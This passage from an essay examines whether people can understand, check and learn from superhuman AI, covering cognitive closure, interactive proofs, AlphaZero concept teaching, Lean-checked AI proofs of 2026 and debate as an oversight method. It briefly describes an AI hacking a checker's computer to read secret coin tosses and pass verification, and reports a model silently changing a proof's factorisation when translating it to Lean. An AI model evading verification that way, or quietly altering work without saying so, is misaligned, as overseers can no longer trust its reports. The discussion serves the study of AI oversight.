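If D is 800, then 10^(−800/400) = 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 99 points, perhaps by winning 98 games and drawing two. The two players need never have met, because each rating comes from games against other people. But we can't work out any of the moves from the ratings. The expected score is the same whether the stronger player attacks recklessly or waits patiently for mistakes.

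The accuracy of such forecasts depends on the record they are based on. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, beat a superhuman Go program in 14 of 15 games. He used a strategy that researchers had discovered by training another program to look for weaknesses. A forecast based on ratings from ordinary games would have given him almost no chance, but the program had seldom if ever faced this strategy.

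AI developers make similar forecasts with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used to train it. Genewein and colleagues describe these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, although some have broken down. The laws usually forecast a language model's average error in predicting text, which isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do.

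Chess also has a fixed definition of winning, whereas we might not know what a superintelligence was trying to do. Outcome forecasts are most useful where people have set the task and can check the result.

### If the level had laws of its own

A psychologist who understood individuals very well but lived before anyone invented money could have predicted that people with coins would still need food and sleep, and would still prefer a good bargain to a bad one. She probably would not have predicted inflation. Similarly, we might correctly identify constraints on a new level of AI before it appears, but not the regularities that would make it a level.

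Physical limits would still hold, because nothing at a higher level can break the laws of a lower one. The AIXI bound would also still apply to any agent that collects rewards in a computable world. But a network of merging copies might not be trying to collect any single reward, in which case it would have no score for the bound to limit.

Predictions about shared goals are less secure because they depend on agents having fairly stable goals. Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that can alter any detail of its own structure. If nobody can infer mental states from physical ones, he argues, such an agent could not work out which beliefs or desires a change would delete, so it would have no use for those concepts. This conclusion does not seem to follow, since the agent could test the change on a copy of itself and watch what the copy did. But if the agent rewrote its goals every few minutes,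 we could not predict much from the goals it had a few hours earlier.

A whole need not be an agent. A market, for example, has no goals of its own, even though its traders do. Behaviour like that on Bostrom's list could still appear in a population without shared goals. If some AI systems gather computing power and use it to run more copies of themselves, they will become more common.

We could still forecast an outcome if we could describe it in terms we already have and had observed similar systems before. Engineers might predict how much electricity the network would use next month, and how many of its assigned tasks it would finish on time, without knowing how it organised the work.

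People would probably need to observe early examples to find the new regularities themselves. Roden allows that disconnection might happen by degrees. A new level could also appear by degrees, so we might learn a good deal from small versions before anyone built a large one, but only if the small versions already had those regularities. Ten water molecules are too few to form an ice crystal, for example, so nobody could discover how water freezes by studying groups of ten.

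## Are there things that human beings could never understand?

Even if someone builds the large system, people might watch it for as long as they like and still not understand it, as a dog could watch chess for years without learning how a bishop moves. A mind is cognitively closed to a truth if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it, however long it tries. Several philosophers and scientists think that human minds are closed to parts of the world, and a superhuman AI might be one of those parts.

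### Minds that lack the right concepts

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind closed to a property or theory if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys are presumably closed to what an electron is, though electrons are still real. He also imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, which is how the philosopher David Hume thought human minds work. This creature could never think of atoms, because it has never perceived one. It could notice that ice melts and wonder why, but melting would always be a mystery to it, even though the explanation is ordinary.

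McGinn thinks we are in this position when we ask how brains produce consciousness. We can learn about our experiences by introspection, but not how they depend on the brain. We can perceive only the brain's spatial features, and he thinks no spatial feature could explain an experience. We often form hypotheses about things we can't perceive, but in his view we introduce only the concepts we need to explain what we have observed, and nothing we observe in a brain requires us to mention consciousness. He thinks greater intelligence alone would not help. No matter how large our descendants' frontal lobes grew, he writes, they would still be unable to solve the problem if they formed concepts the way we do.

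Even if this argument holds for consciousness, it does not apply to a new level in AI. People would look for the level's regularities in what the system does, which they can observe, and McGinn allows that we can introduce concepts to explain our observations. We might be unable to conceive of the system's experiences, if it had any, just as he thinks we can't conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes. But biologists have still learned a great deal about how bats navigate this way.

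In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) gave the name epistemic boundedness to the broader thesis that constraints built into human beings limit which problems we can solve, and therefore what we can know. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), Fodor's reason is that any finite mind has a structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. That would apply to a superintelligence as much as to us. But it doesn't establish where our limits lie, so we can't infer that a superhuman system falls outside them.

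People can also borrow concepts, which makes such limits harder to draw. Most of us can say true things about quarks only because we rely on physicists, who rely on their instruments. If only a machine had a concept, we would have to rely on the machine.

### Is human mathematics too narrow?

The physicist David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, argues from evolution that human understanding has limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors no more intelligence than they needed to survive as omnivores in the African savanna. If a complete science of reality requires an ability they had no use for, we probably lack it. He also makes a statistical argument, which he admits is crude, that we should expect to be unable to grasp the whole of physical reality because no other species we know of can.

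We could use the same statistics to argue that human beings can't do algebra, because no other species can. The evolutionary argument is better, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. The philosopher Michael Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, accepts that biology may constrain science but warns against concluding from this that we could never understand parts of the world.

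Wolpert's more original argument is about the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite set (his example, "1 + 1 = 2", has five), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human speech has the same form. He thinks it would be remarkably lucky if a tool that people developed for everyday conversation could describe everything there is. He has a similar doubt about category theory, which describes almost all other branches of mathematics in terms of objects and the arrows between them. Many mathematicians find this simplicity beautiful, but Wolpert thinks it might reflect the limits of their minds.

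Wolpert compares us with a paramecium, a single-celled creature that cannot conceive of a question. There may be something as basic as the question that we can't conceive of either. Mathematicians write about infinitely long sentences, but they have to do so in finite ones. Wolpert concedes that his own essay is also made of finite strings, so by its own argument it may be incomplete. He also concedes that we may never settle the matter.

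All this may be true of the universe, but it gives us less reason to expect that we could never understand a digital AI. A program is a finite string of symbols, and so is a complete record of everything the program has read, computed and written. If using finite strings of symbols limits human mathematics, it also limits a superintelligence, unless engineers build one from something other than digital computers.

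Wolpert also argues that there is no general method for predicting what will happen when many AI systems interact. He expects them to deal with one another through smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that run automatically, and these contracts can express any computation. He mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs interacted and the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points within minutes. But the lack of a general method affects every predictor that runs on a computer, however intelligent, and people can still understand many particular cases. For example, anyone can learn how a glider moves in the Game of Life, which can also express any computation.

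### Are people like simple automata?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence could not explain some of its decisions in a way that was both completely accurate and comprehensible. For example, an AI might decide on a mortgage by weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. The applicant would learn very little from a list of all hundred facts and their weights, but an explanation that gave only the two most important would leave out 98 that also counted.

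Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can give each of the eight a shorter version of its own. The same holds for strings of any length. He infers that some decisions have no accurate explanation that is simpler than the whole system, and adds that another AI would have the same trouble with them.

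The counting is correct, but it is odd to require complete accuracy of an explanation. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £3,000 more. She can act on that, although it leaves out nearly everything about the model. Yampolskiy also argues that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and so can't fully understand a mind that has more. By this standard nobody understands the air in a concert hall, which has far more possible states than a brain, although we can easily predict how long a note will take to reach the back row.

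He thinks we will get the kind of explanation that adults give a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. But the usual answer about a seed and an egg is roughly true, and it gives the child a starting point for learning more.

Yampolskiy's boldest comparison is with automata, the simplified machines that computer scientists use to study computation. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose one with ten states has to check whether a row of a's is as long as the row of b's after it. There are eleven possible numbers of a's from zero to ten, so at least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state. From then on it can't tell those two apart, so it will get some rows wrong. A Turing machine, which has an unlimited tape to write on, can do the task for rows of any length. Yampolskiy thinks people will fail to understand some of a superintelligence's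 explanations, just as the finite automaton fails at this task.

But a person with pencil and paper can check rows of any length too, by crossing off one *a* for each *b*, which the ten-state automaton could not do however long it ran. She is in the same class as the machine and differs from it only in time and memory, as in the objection to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. Yampolskiy grants that people would be in the same class given infinite time, and claims only that they would fail in practice. If we are strict about memory, every machine that anyone could build has a finite number of states, so a superintelligence is a finite automaton as well.

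### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that human beings are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In a reply quoted in the online post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch says that if we lack only speed and memory, we can understand those aspects with the help of computers, just as people have used pencil and paper for centuries. He thinks an AI would also be a universal explainer, so it would not differ from us in kind.

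Someone who can carry out any computation can't necessarily explain everything. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that he could have learned the basic operations of logic in kindergarten and then performed any computation, without having any idea why he was doing it.

Deutsch thinks that people understand things by guessing at explanations and then criticising them, not only by following rules. This describes science well, but we can't infer from a theorem about Turing machines that such guessing will eventually reach every explanation.

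An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether everyone can explain what the smartest people can, and pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults fall into the lowest band of a national literacy survey, whose members can't do tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Poor schooling may account for much of this. Even so, what someone could do in principle may be a bad guide to what they will do in their lifetime.

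### A million million steps

Suppose an AI system proved a theorem in 10¹² steps, each simple enough for a person to check in a second. Since a person can carry out any computation, she could check the whole proof, but it would take her about 32,000 years.

Ten thousand people could share the work, because all the steps are already written down, and working without sleep they would finish in a little over three years. But if they made one mistake in every million steps, they would make a million mistakes in total, and nobody would have read more than a ten-thousandth of the proof. A computer that checked a billion steps a second would take about 17 minutes. We would then have good reason to believe the theorem, but we might not understand why it was true.

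However, the number of steps is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹² takes almost 10¹² steps if we add them one at a time. But if we pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, every pair comes to 10¹² + 1. There are half of 10¹² pairs, so the total is

½ × 10¹² × (10¹² + 1)

A twelve-year-old can follow this. The AI's theorem might also have a short proof that nobody has found yet. But some theorems have no short proof, and being able to carry out any computation doesn't change that.

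### Walls and swamps

Boudry and colleagues give better grounds for optimism than Deutsch, because most of their case rests on what people have already understood. They distinguish representing something, which means having an accurate theory of it, from imagining it, which means grasping that theory intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners and 32 edges, but they probably can't picture one the way we picture a cube. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although Richard Feynman thought he could safely say that nobody understood it.

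Two of the three, Vlerick and Boudry, had already used this distinction against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), which argues that we might have the right theory and still find it baffling. If McGinn thinks we are closed to quantum mechanics, which is also baffling, then closure is compatible with excellent science. If he thinks we are not, then our bafflement about consciousness is weak evidence that we are closed to consciousness. A science of superhuman AI might likewise consist of equations that work well but that nobody finds intuitive, and most people would count it as a success.

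Boudry and colleagues also object that pessimists consider only the unaided brain, while scientists use tools and work together. No climate scientist could model the atmosphere in her head. Probably nobody understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but the scientific community as a whole does. Boudry and colleagues imagine aliens who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and concluded that creatures adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since then.

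They expect any limit to human science to resemble a swamp more than a wall. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but progress would never have to stop. They think a pessimist would have to show that no possible combination of tools could help, including tools that nobody has invented.

Pessimists don't have to show that there is an absolute barrier to human understanding, because increasing difficulty can stop people just as surely. If each discovery took twice as much work as the one before, the thirtieth from now would take about a billion times as much work as the most recent one. The history of science is also a biased sample of problems, because we remember the ones people solved and have no record of those nobody managed to formulate.

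A more important difficulty is that, in all these examples, people developed the theories with the help of tools. If an AI system developed the theories and people only read its forecasts, people and AI together might understand a great deal, but it would be a stretch to call this human science.

### Would a new level be easier to understand?

There is a good argument that a superhuman system would be easier to understand if it formed a new level of organisation. By the effective-theory test, a level must have a compact description. People could write that description down, teach it and apply it with pencil and paper, provided they could acquire its concepts.

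If there is no compact theory of the system, the only way to find out what it will do is to run it, or something just as detailed. This would be true for any mind, including a second superintelligence or the system itself trying to predict its own behaviour.

McGinn makes a similar distinction. A problem is relatively closed if some minds can solve it and others can't, as humans can do arithmetic and armadillos can't. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Fodor doubted that there is much difference between the two. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, which reviewed McGinn's essays on consciousness for the London Review of Books, he wrote that our only real notion of explanation is explanation for us. He asked how having no explanation of consciousness would differ from having one that only God can understand.

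We could sometimes tell whether an AI system's behaviour has a compact theory that humans can't understand or no compact theory at all. If a second AI system reliably predicted what the first would do, using far less computation than it takes to run the first, there would be some sort of compact theory, even if no person could follow it. If many capable systems tried this and failed, we would have some reason to think that no compact theory exists.

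People often acquire unfamiliar concepts by building one comparison on another. Isaac Newton explained how a planet stays in orbit by imagining a cannon on a high mountain that fired a ball so fast it kept falling round the Earth without landing. Once people were used to orbits, Ernest Rutherford could compare the atom to the solar system. Boudry and colleagues point out that physics students still learn Rutherford's model first, then learn why it fails and move on to a better one. Beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the equations, but experts often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. The concept of a wave function isn't innate, and people might learn the concepts of a new level of organisation by similar steps.

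### How this argument could fail

The biggest problem is that whether a theory is "compact" depends on the mind using it. Suppose that a million numbers are enough to describe a system of a trillion numbers. The description is a million times shorter than the system, but it would fill about 2,500 pages. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so they might never see how it all fitted together, while a mind that could hold a million items might find it as easy as we find the gas laws. Many theories could therefore be compact only to a larger mind. This argument is a better version of Yampolskiy's claim that we would fail in practice. People might still learn such a theory in parts, as doctors specialise in different parts of the body, but only if it could be divided that way.

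A short theory, such as the rules of the Game of Life, can also be hard to use. Yampolskiy cites a 1998 paper by José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado, who distinguish how hard something is to comprehend from how far it can be compressed. So a level would be easy for us to understand only if its laws and predictions were both short.

The length of a theory also depends on its vocabulary. A law might be short, such as "Z falls whenever it gets too high", while the definition of Z involves a billion numbers from inside the network. People could get round this by building an instrument that measures Z, much as they used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules. With such an instrument, people could represent the new level without being able to imagine it, at least at first.

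A theory might also go out of date before anyone had learned it. A student needs perhaps ten years to get from her first algebra lesson to quantum mechanics. If a system reorganised itself every month, and its regularities changed each time, people might always be studying a version that no longer existed. Given enough time, they could have understood each version, but only another machine could have learned it soon enough to use it.

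Wolpert would add that we might never think to look for the right kind of regularity, just as the paramecium never thinks to ask a question. This is less worrying for a digital system than for the universe, because a computer can search for groupings that nobody has thought of. But people would have to tell the computer what to predict, and they might leave out the behaviour that the new level would explain.

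Researchers can partly test whether people can learn concepts that a machine found first, and they have begun to do so with programs that play games better than anyone alive.

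## How far have people been able to check and learn from superhuman systems?

So far, people have been much better at verifying what superhuman systems produce than at learning from it. We can often check an answer that we could never have found, and we can do so without understanding why it is correct. For example, opening a safe by trying every combination might take weeks, but anyone can test a proposed combination in seconds without learning how the lock works.

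### Questioning a prover who knows far more than the checker

In the 1980s, computer scientists asked how much a checker with limited computing power could verify by questioning a prover who had unlimited computing power but might be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff called such an exchange an interactive proof. László Babai, who independently had much the same idea, named the checker Arthur and the prover Merlin.

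Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson published a good example in 1986, involving networks of points joined by links. Two networks have the same structure if relabelling the points of one can turn it into the other. A ring of six points and two separate rings of three have different structures, although both have six points and six links. If two networks have the same structure, Merlin can prove it by listing which point of one matches which point of the other. But nobody knows of a short written proof that works whenever the structures differ, and trying every possible matching soon becomes impractical, since two networks of only 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ matchings.

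Suppose that Merlin claims two networks differ. Arthur can test him like this:

1. Arthur secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks.
2. He relabels its points at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin says which network it came from.
4. Arthur rejects the claim if Merlin is wrong, and otherwise starts again with a new toss.

If the networks do differ, Merlin can always recognise which one he is looking at. If they have the same structure, the relabelled network is equally likely to have come from either, so he can only guess. A false claim therefore survives one round with a probability of ½, and 20 rounds with a probability of

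(½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million. Greater intelligence would not improve Merlin's odds, because nothing he sees tells him how the coin landed. But the toss has to stay secret. An AI system that had broken into Arthur's computer could read each toss and pass every round.

Arthur ends up convinced that the networks differ without knowing anything about how they differ. He also can't convince anyone else by showing them a record of the conversation, because he knew the right answer to each of his questions and could have written the whole record without Merlin.

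In 1990 Adi Shamir proved which claims this method can verify, a result known as IP = PSPACE. A checker with a coin to toss and a reasonable amount of time can verify exactly those claims that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory could settle, however long the computer took. ("Reasonable" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.) For example, a computer could find out whether White can force checkmate within 100 moves by trying every line of play and reusing the same memory each time, but the stars would burn out before it finished. Merlin could convince Arthur of the answer in a conversation of manageable length.

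The method first turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ − 2x. To defend a false statement, Merlin has to supply a false polynomial. Two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* agree for at most *d* values of x, so when Arthur picks a value at random from an enormous range, the false polynomial almost certainly gives the wrong answer there. Merlin then has another false statement to defend. The statements get simpler each round, until Arthur can work out the last one himself.

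Shamir's theorem does not cover claims that nobody can state precisely enough to turn into arithmetic, such as the claim that a tax is fair. Nor does it cover some precise questions, including the general question of whether a given program will ever stop. It also assumes that Merlin can do any calculation, whereas a real superintelligence would face physical limits, and might know that something was true without being able to compute the replies that would convince a checker.

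### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess is a good place to study whether people can learn from a machine, because AlphaZero taught itself to play without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

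AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers looked for weighted combinations of the numbers inside its network that were consistently higher along the continuation it preferred than along inferior ones, and treated each combination as a candidate concept. They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping only those that were teachable and new. A concept counted as teachable if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated it, chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. A concept counted as new if it was easier to construct from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the games of strong human players.

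Each grandmaster first chose moves in positions that illustrated three or four of the remaining concepts. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Each stage had 12 to 16 positions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
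|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from about a quarter of the positions to just under half. This is encouraging, because players this strong have little left to learn from ordinary lessons. But four is a very small sample, and the fourth grandmaster's gain was a single position. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions, so practice or an easier second set could explain some of the improvement. A player might also choose AlphaZero's move because she has picked up its style, without understanding the idea behind the move.

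Schut and colleagues kept only the concepts that a weaker program could learn. That was sensible if they wanted to teach people something, but it also means we can't tell from their experiment how much AlphaZero has learned that no person could.

Evidence from Go covers far more players, though nobody controlled what they studied. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves rose after AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Some of this is probably memorisation, since professionals can learn a program's usual openings by heart. Still, the moves improved whether or not the players could explain them, which suggests that people have learned something from programs they cannot beat.

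### The four-colour theorem

Since 1976, mathematicians have had a correct proof that nobody can read in full. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved Francis Guthrie's 1852 conjecture that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They listed 1,936 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. They then used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that any map that needed a fifth colour and contained one of these arrangements could be made smaller and still need a fifth colour. This means there can be no smallest map needing a fifth colour, and so no such map at all.

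Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Paul Halmos complained that it relied on an oracle and that he found it hard to say what anyone had learned. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined Martians who revere a mathematical genius called Simon. They can follow his early proofs, but later ones are too long for anyone to check, and eventually the Martians accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko worried that trusting the computer was rather like trusting Simon, except that people had better evidence that the computer was reliable.

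The disappointed mathematicians wanted a proof to explain its result, and a list of 1,936 cases explains very little. This ideal goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that the premises of a demonstration should be "explanatory of the conclusion". Granville quotes him at the start of an account of why people want proofs.

Doubts about correctness faded over the next three decades. The best-known mistake that readers found was in the part of the proof that people had checked by hand, and Appel and Haken corrected it. In 1997 another team produced a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check the whole argument. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Mathematicians who use one to check Simon's proofs need to trust only the program, not Simon, and the program can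 be short enough for people to examine.

Understanding has improved less. Every known proof still needs a computer to check it. But discharging, the technique used to produce the list of arrangements, has become a standard tool in the study of networks, so mathematicians did learn something from the proof, mostly from the part that people had thought of.

### The proofs of 2026

AI systems now produce proofs faster than anyone can read them, and their developers often supply a version that a computer can check in Lean, the most popular proof assistant. The Navier–Stokes proof is the best example of what a Lean check does and does not settle. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that they do. In the company's solution,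 a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

Mathematicians immediately recognised how the result fitted into existing research. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), it relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many layers of fluid motion, each well behaved by itself, to produce a flow that reaches infinite speed. The force they used was not smooth enough to meet the conditions of the prize, and the AI agents closed this gap. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was thrilled and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa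 the heroes of the story. Two weeks later, however, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians were learning little from the solution.

There was also a problem with the written version. A Lean check establishes that the Lean code proves the theorem, but the accompanying paper may contain a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof, which factorises the expression as

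(x − 1)(x + 1)²

The proof's factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while the original expression gives 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the bad proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the check had succeeded might conclude that the original proof was sound.

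Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in OpenAI's paper requires information about four further derivatives of a function (its rate of change, the rate of change of that, and so on), while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean and is derived differently. They say that the Lean check is no reason to think the paper is right, though they do not say it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who study the paper may therefore be studying an argument that nobody has verified, while the verified argument is in code that is much harder to read.

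### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, which an unreleased model had written when given about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that each result took about three hours of computing on average, and that many but not all have Lean proofs. One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from its general trend. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every zero is a complex number with a real part of ½. The manuscript claims the weaker result that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a person who had done this would win an instant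 Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the papers anyone has read carefully. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of its writer found one of his favourite problems in the collection and could not make sense of the solution. He said he would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. When International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

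Before the October release, more than two dozen Fields medallists signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. After the release, an association for human mathematics asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* quotes the association's statement, which called the publication of 700 files at once a demonstration of power, not scholarship.

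The companies do not always publish enough for outsiders to check their results. Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof because a committee of five physicists first wanted to be convinced that it was correct. Outsiders have no more reason to believe this result than the Martians had to believe Simon.

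### A proof that its author does not fully understand

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without pausing to think, for eight hours a day, would take about 600 days.

The checking took a day. Lean users had worried about cheating in December 2025, when one of them pointed out in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) that people had found many ways to cheat a proposed system for certifying proofs. The people who checked Alpöge's code therefore exported the proof to a form that could not carry malicious code, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran several independent checkers on it, two of which come with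 formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem. They also confirmed that the statement at the top of the file matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's main mathematical library. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that one checker accepted the proof in just over three minutes and another in 28.

This is the nearest thing yet to Arthur's position in an interactive proof. It is very strong evidence that the hypothesis is true, but much weaker evidence that anyone knows why. Alpöge chose the general approach, but Claude supplied some of the key steps. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted in a footnote that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, but said that mathematicians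 had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Hardly anyone had doubted it, so confirmation matters less to them than new ideas would.

The proof is stranger than Appel and Haken's in this respect, because they understood their strategy and left a computer to handle the repetitive cases, whereas Alpöge does not yet fully understand parts of the strategy. Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it outrageous to release a proof in that state. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin. Calegari seems right that a verified proof is useful to someone who wants to understand the theorem. They can search it for ideas knowing that it contains a complete argument, which they could not know about a promising but unfinished attempt.

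Mathematicians have started to explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped produce. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of its methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Alpöge says that the code is full of garbage and expects most of the argument to prove unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If that proof holds up, the Riemann hypothesis will not be a truth that only a machine could establish.

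Official acceptance will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in early December that it had not decided whether Alpöge would receive the prize and that he expected the proof to take time to understand.

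Formally checking a proof can help people understand it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem of his that he was not completely sure about. As they broke his argument into smaller steps, he came to see more clearly why it worked. But people wrote that Lean code, and they asked Scholze questions as they went. When an AI system writes the code, somebody has to explain the proof afterwards. Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on an earlier fluid problem, called the first AI-written proof he received the most horrendous he had ever read. According to Scientific American, the two then went through it step by step to put it into a form that other researchers could understand.

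The backlog is likely to grow. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost of the Navier–Stokes proof at several million dollars. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a run that cost $4 million in 2026 would cost about $1,000 in 2032. Mathematicians' reading speed is unlikely to increase at a similar rate, so they will depend increasingly on AI systems to explain the proofs as well as find them.

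### Beyond chess and mathematics

In chess the rules determine who has won, and in mathematics a proof either follows from the axioms or does not. Few other subjects have such a definite test of success.

Biologists can best check a system's answers when an experiment can settle the question. Since 1994 they have run a regular contest in which computer programs predict the shapes of proteins. Laboratories have measured the shapes but not published them, so nobody can look up the answers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold made many predictions that were about as accurate as the measurements. This record gave biologists reason to trust the program, although a predicted shape does not explain how the protein folds into it. A new drug is much harder to check, because clinical trials take years and some side effects appear only after the trials have ended.

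Explanations also matter more in subjects where verification is weaker, such as biology and economics, than in mathematics. A theorem with a verified proof stays true wherever its assumptions hold, even if nobody understands the proof. A drug that works in healthy adults may not work in children, and doctors who know how it works can make a much better guess about whether it will. Similarly, an economic policy that succeeded in one country may fail in another, and economists who know why it succeeded can make a much better guess about where else it will work.

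Policy is also hard to check because people disagree about what counts as success, and a government can't run the same decade twice to compare two policies. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge. They showed that, in an idealised model, a judge with limited time who listens to two perfect debaters can settle the same class of questions as in Shamir's theorem. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tried debate with language models. Two models that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and people who hadn't read the story chose between the answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help.

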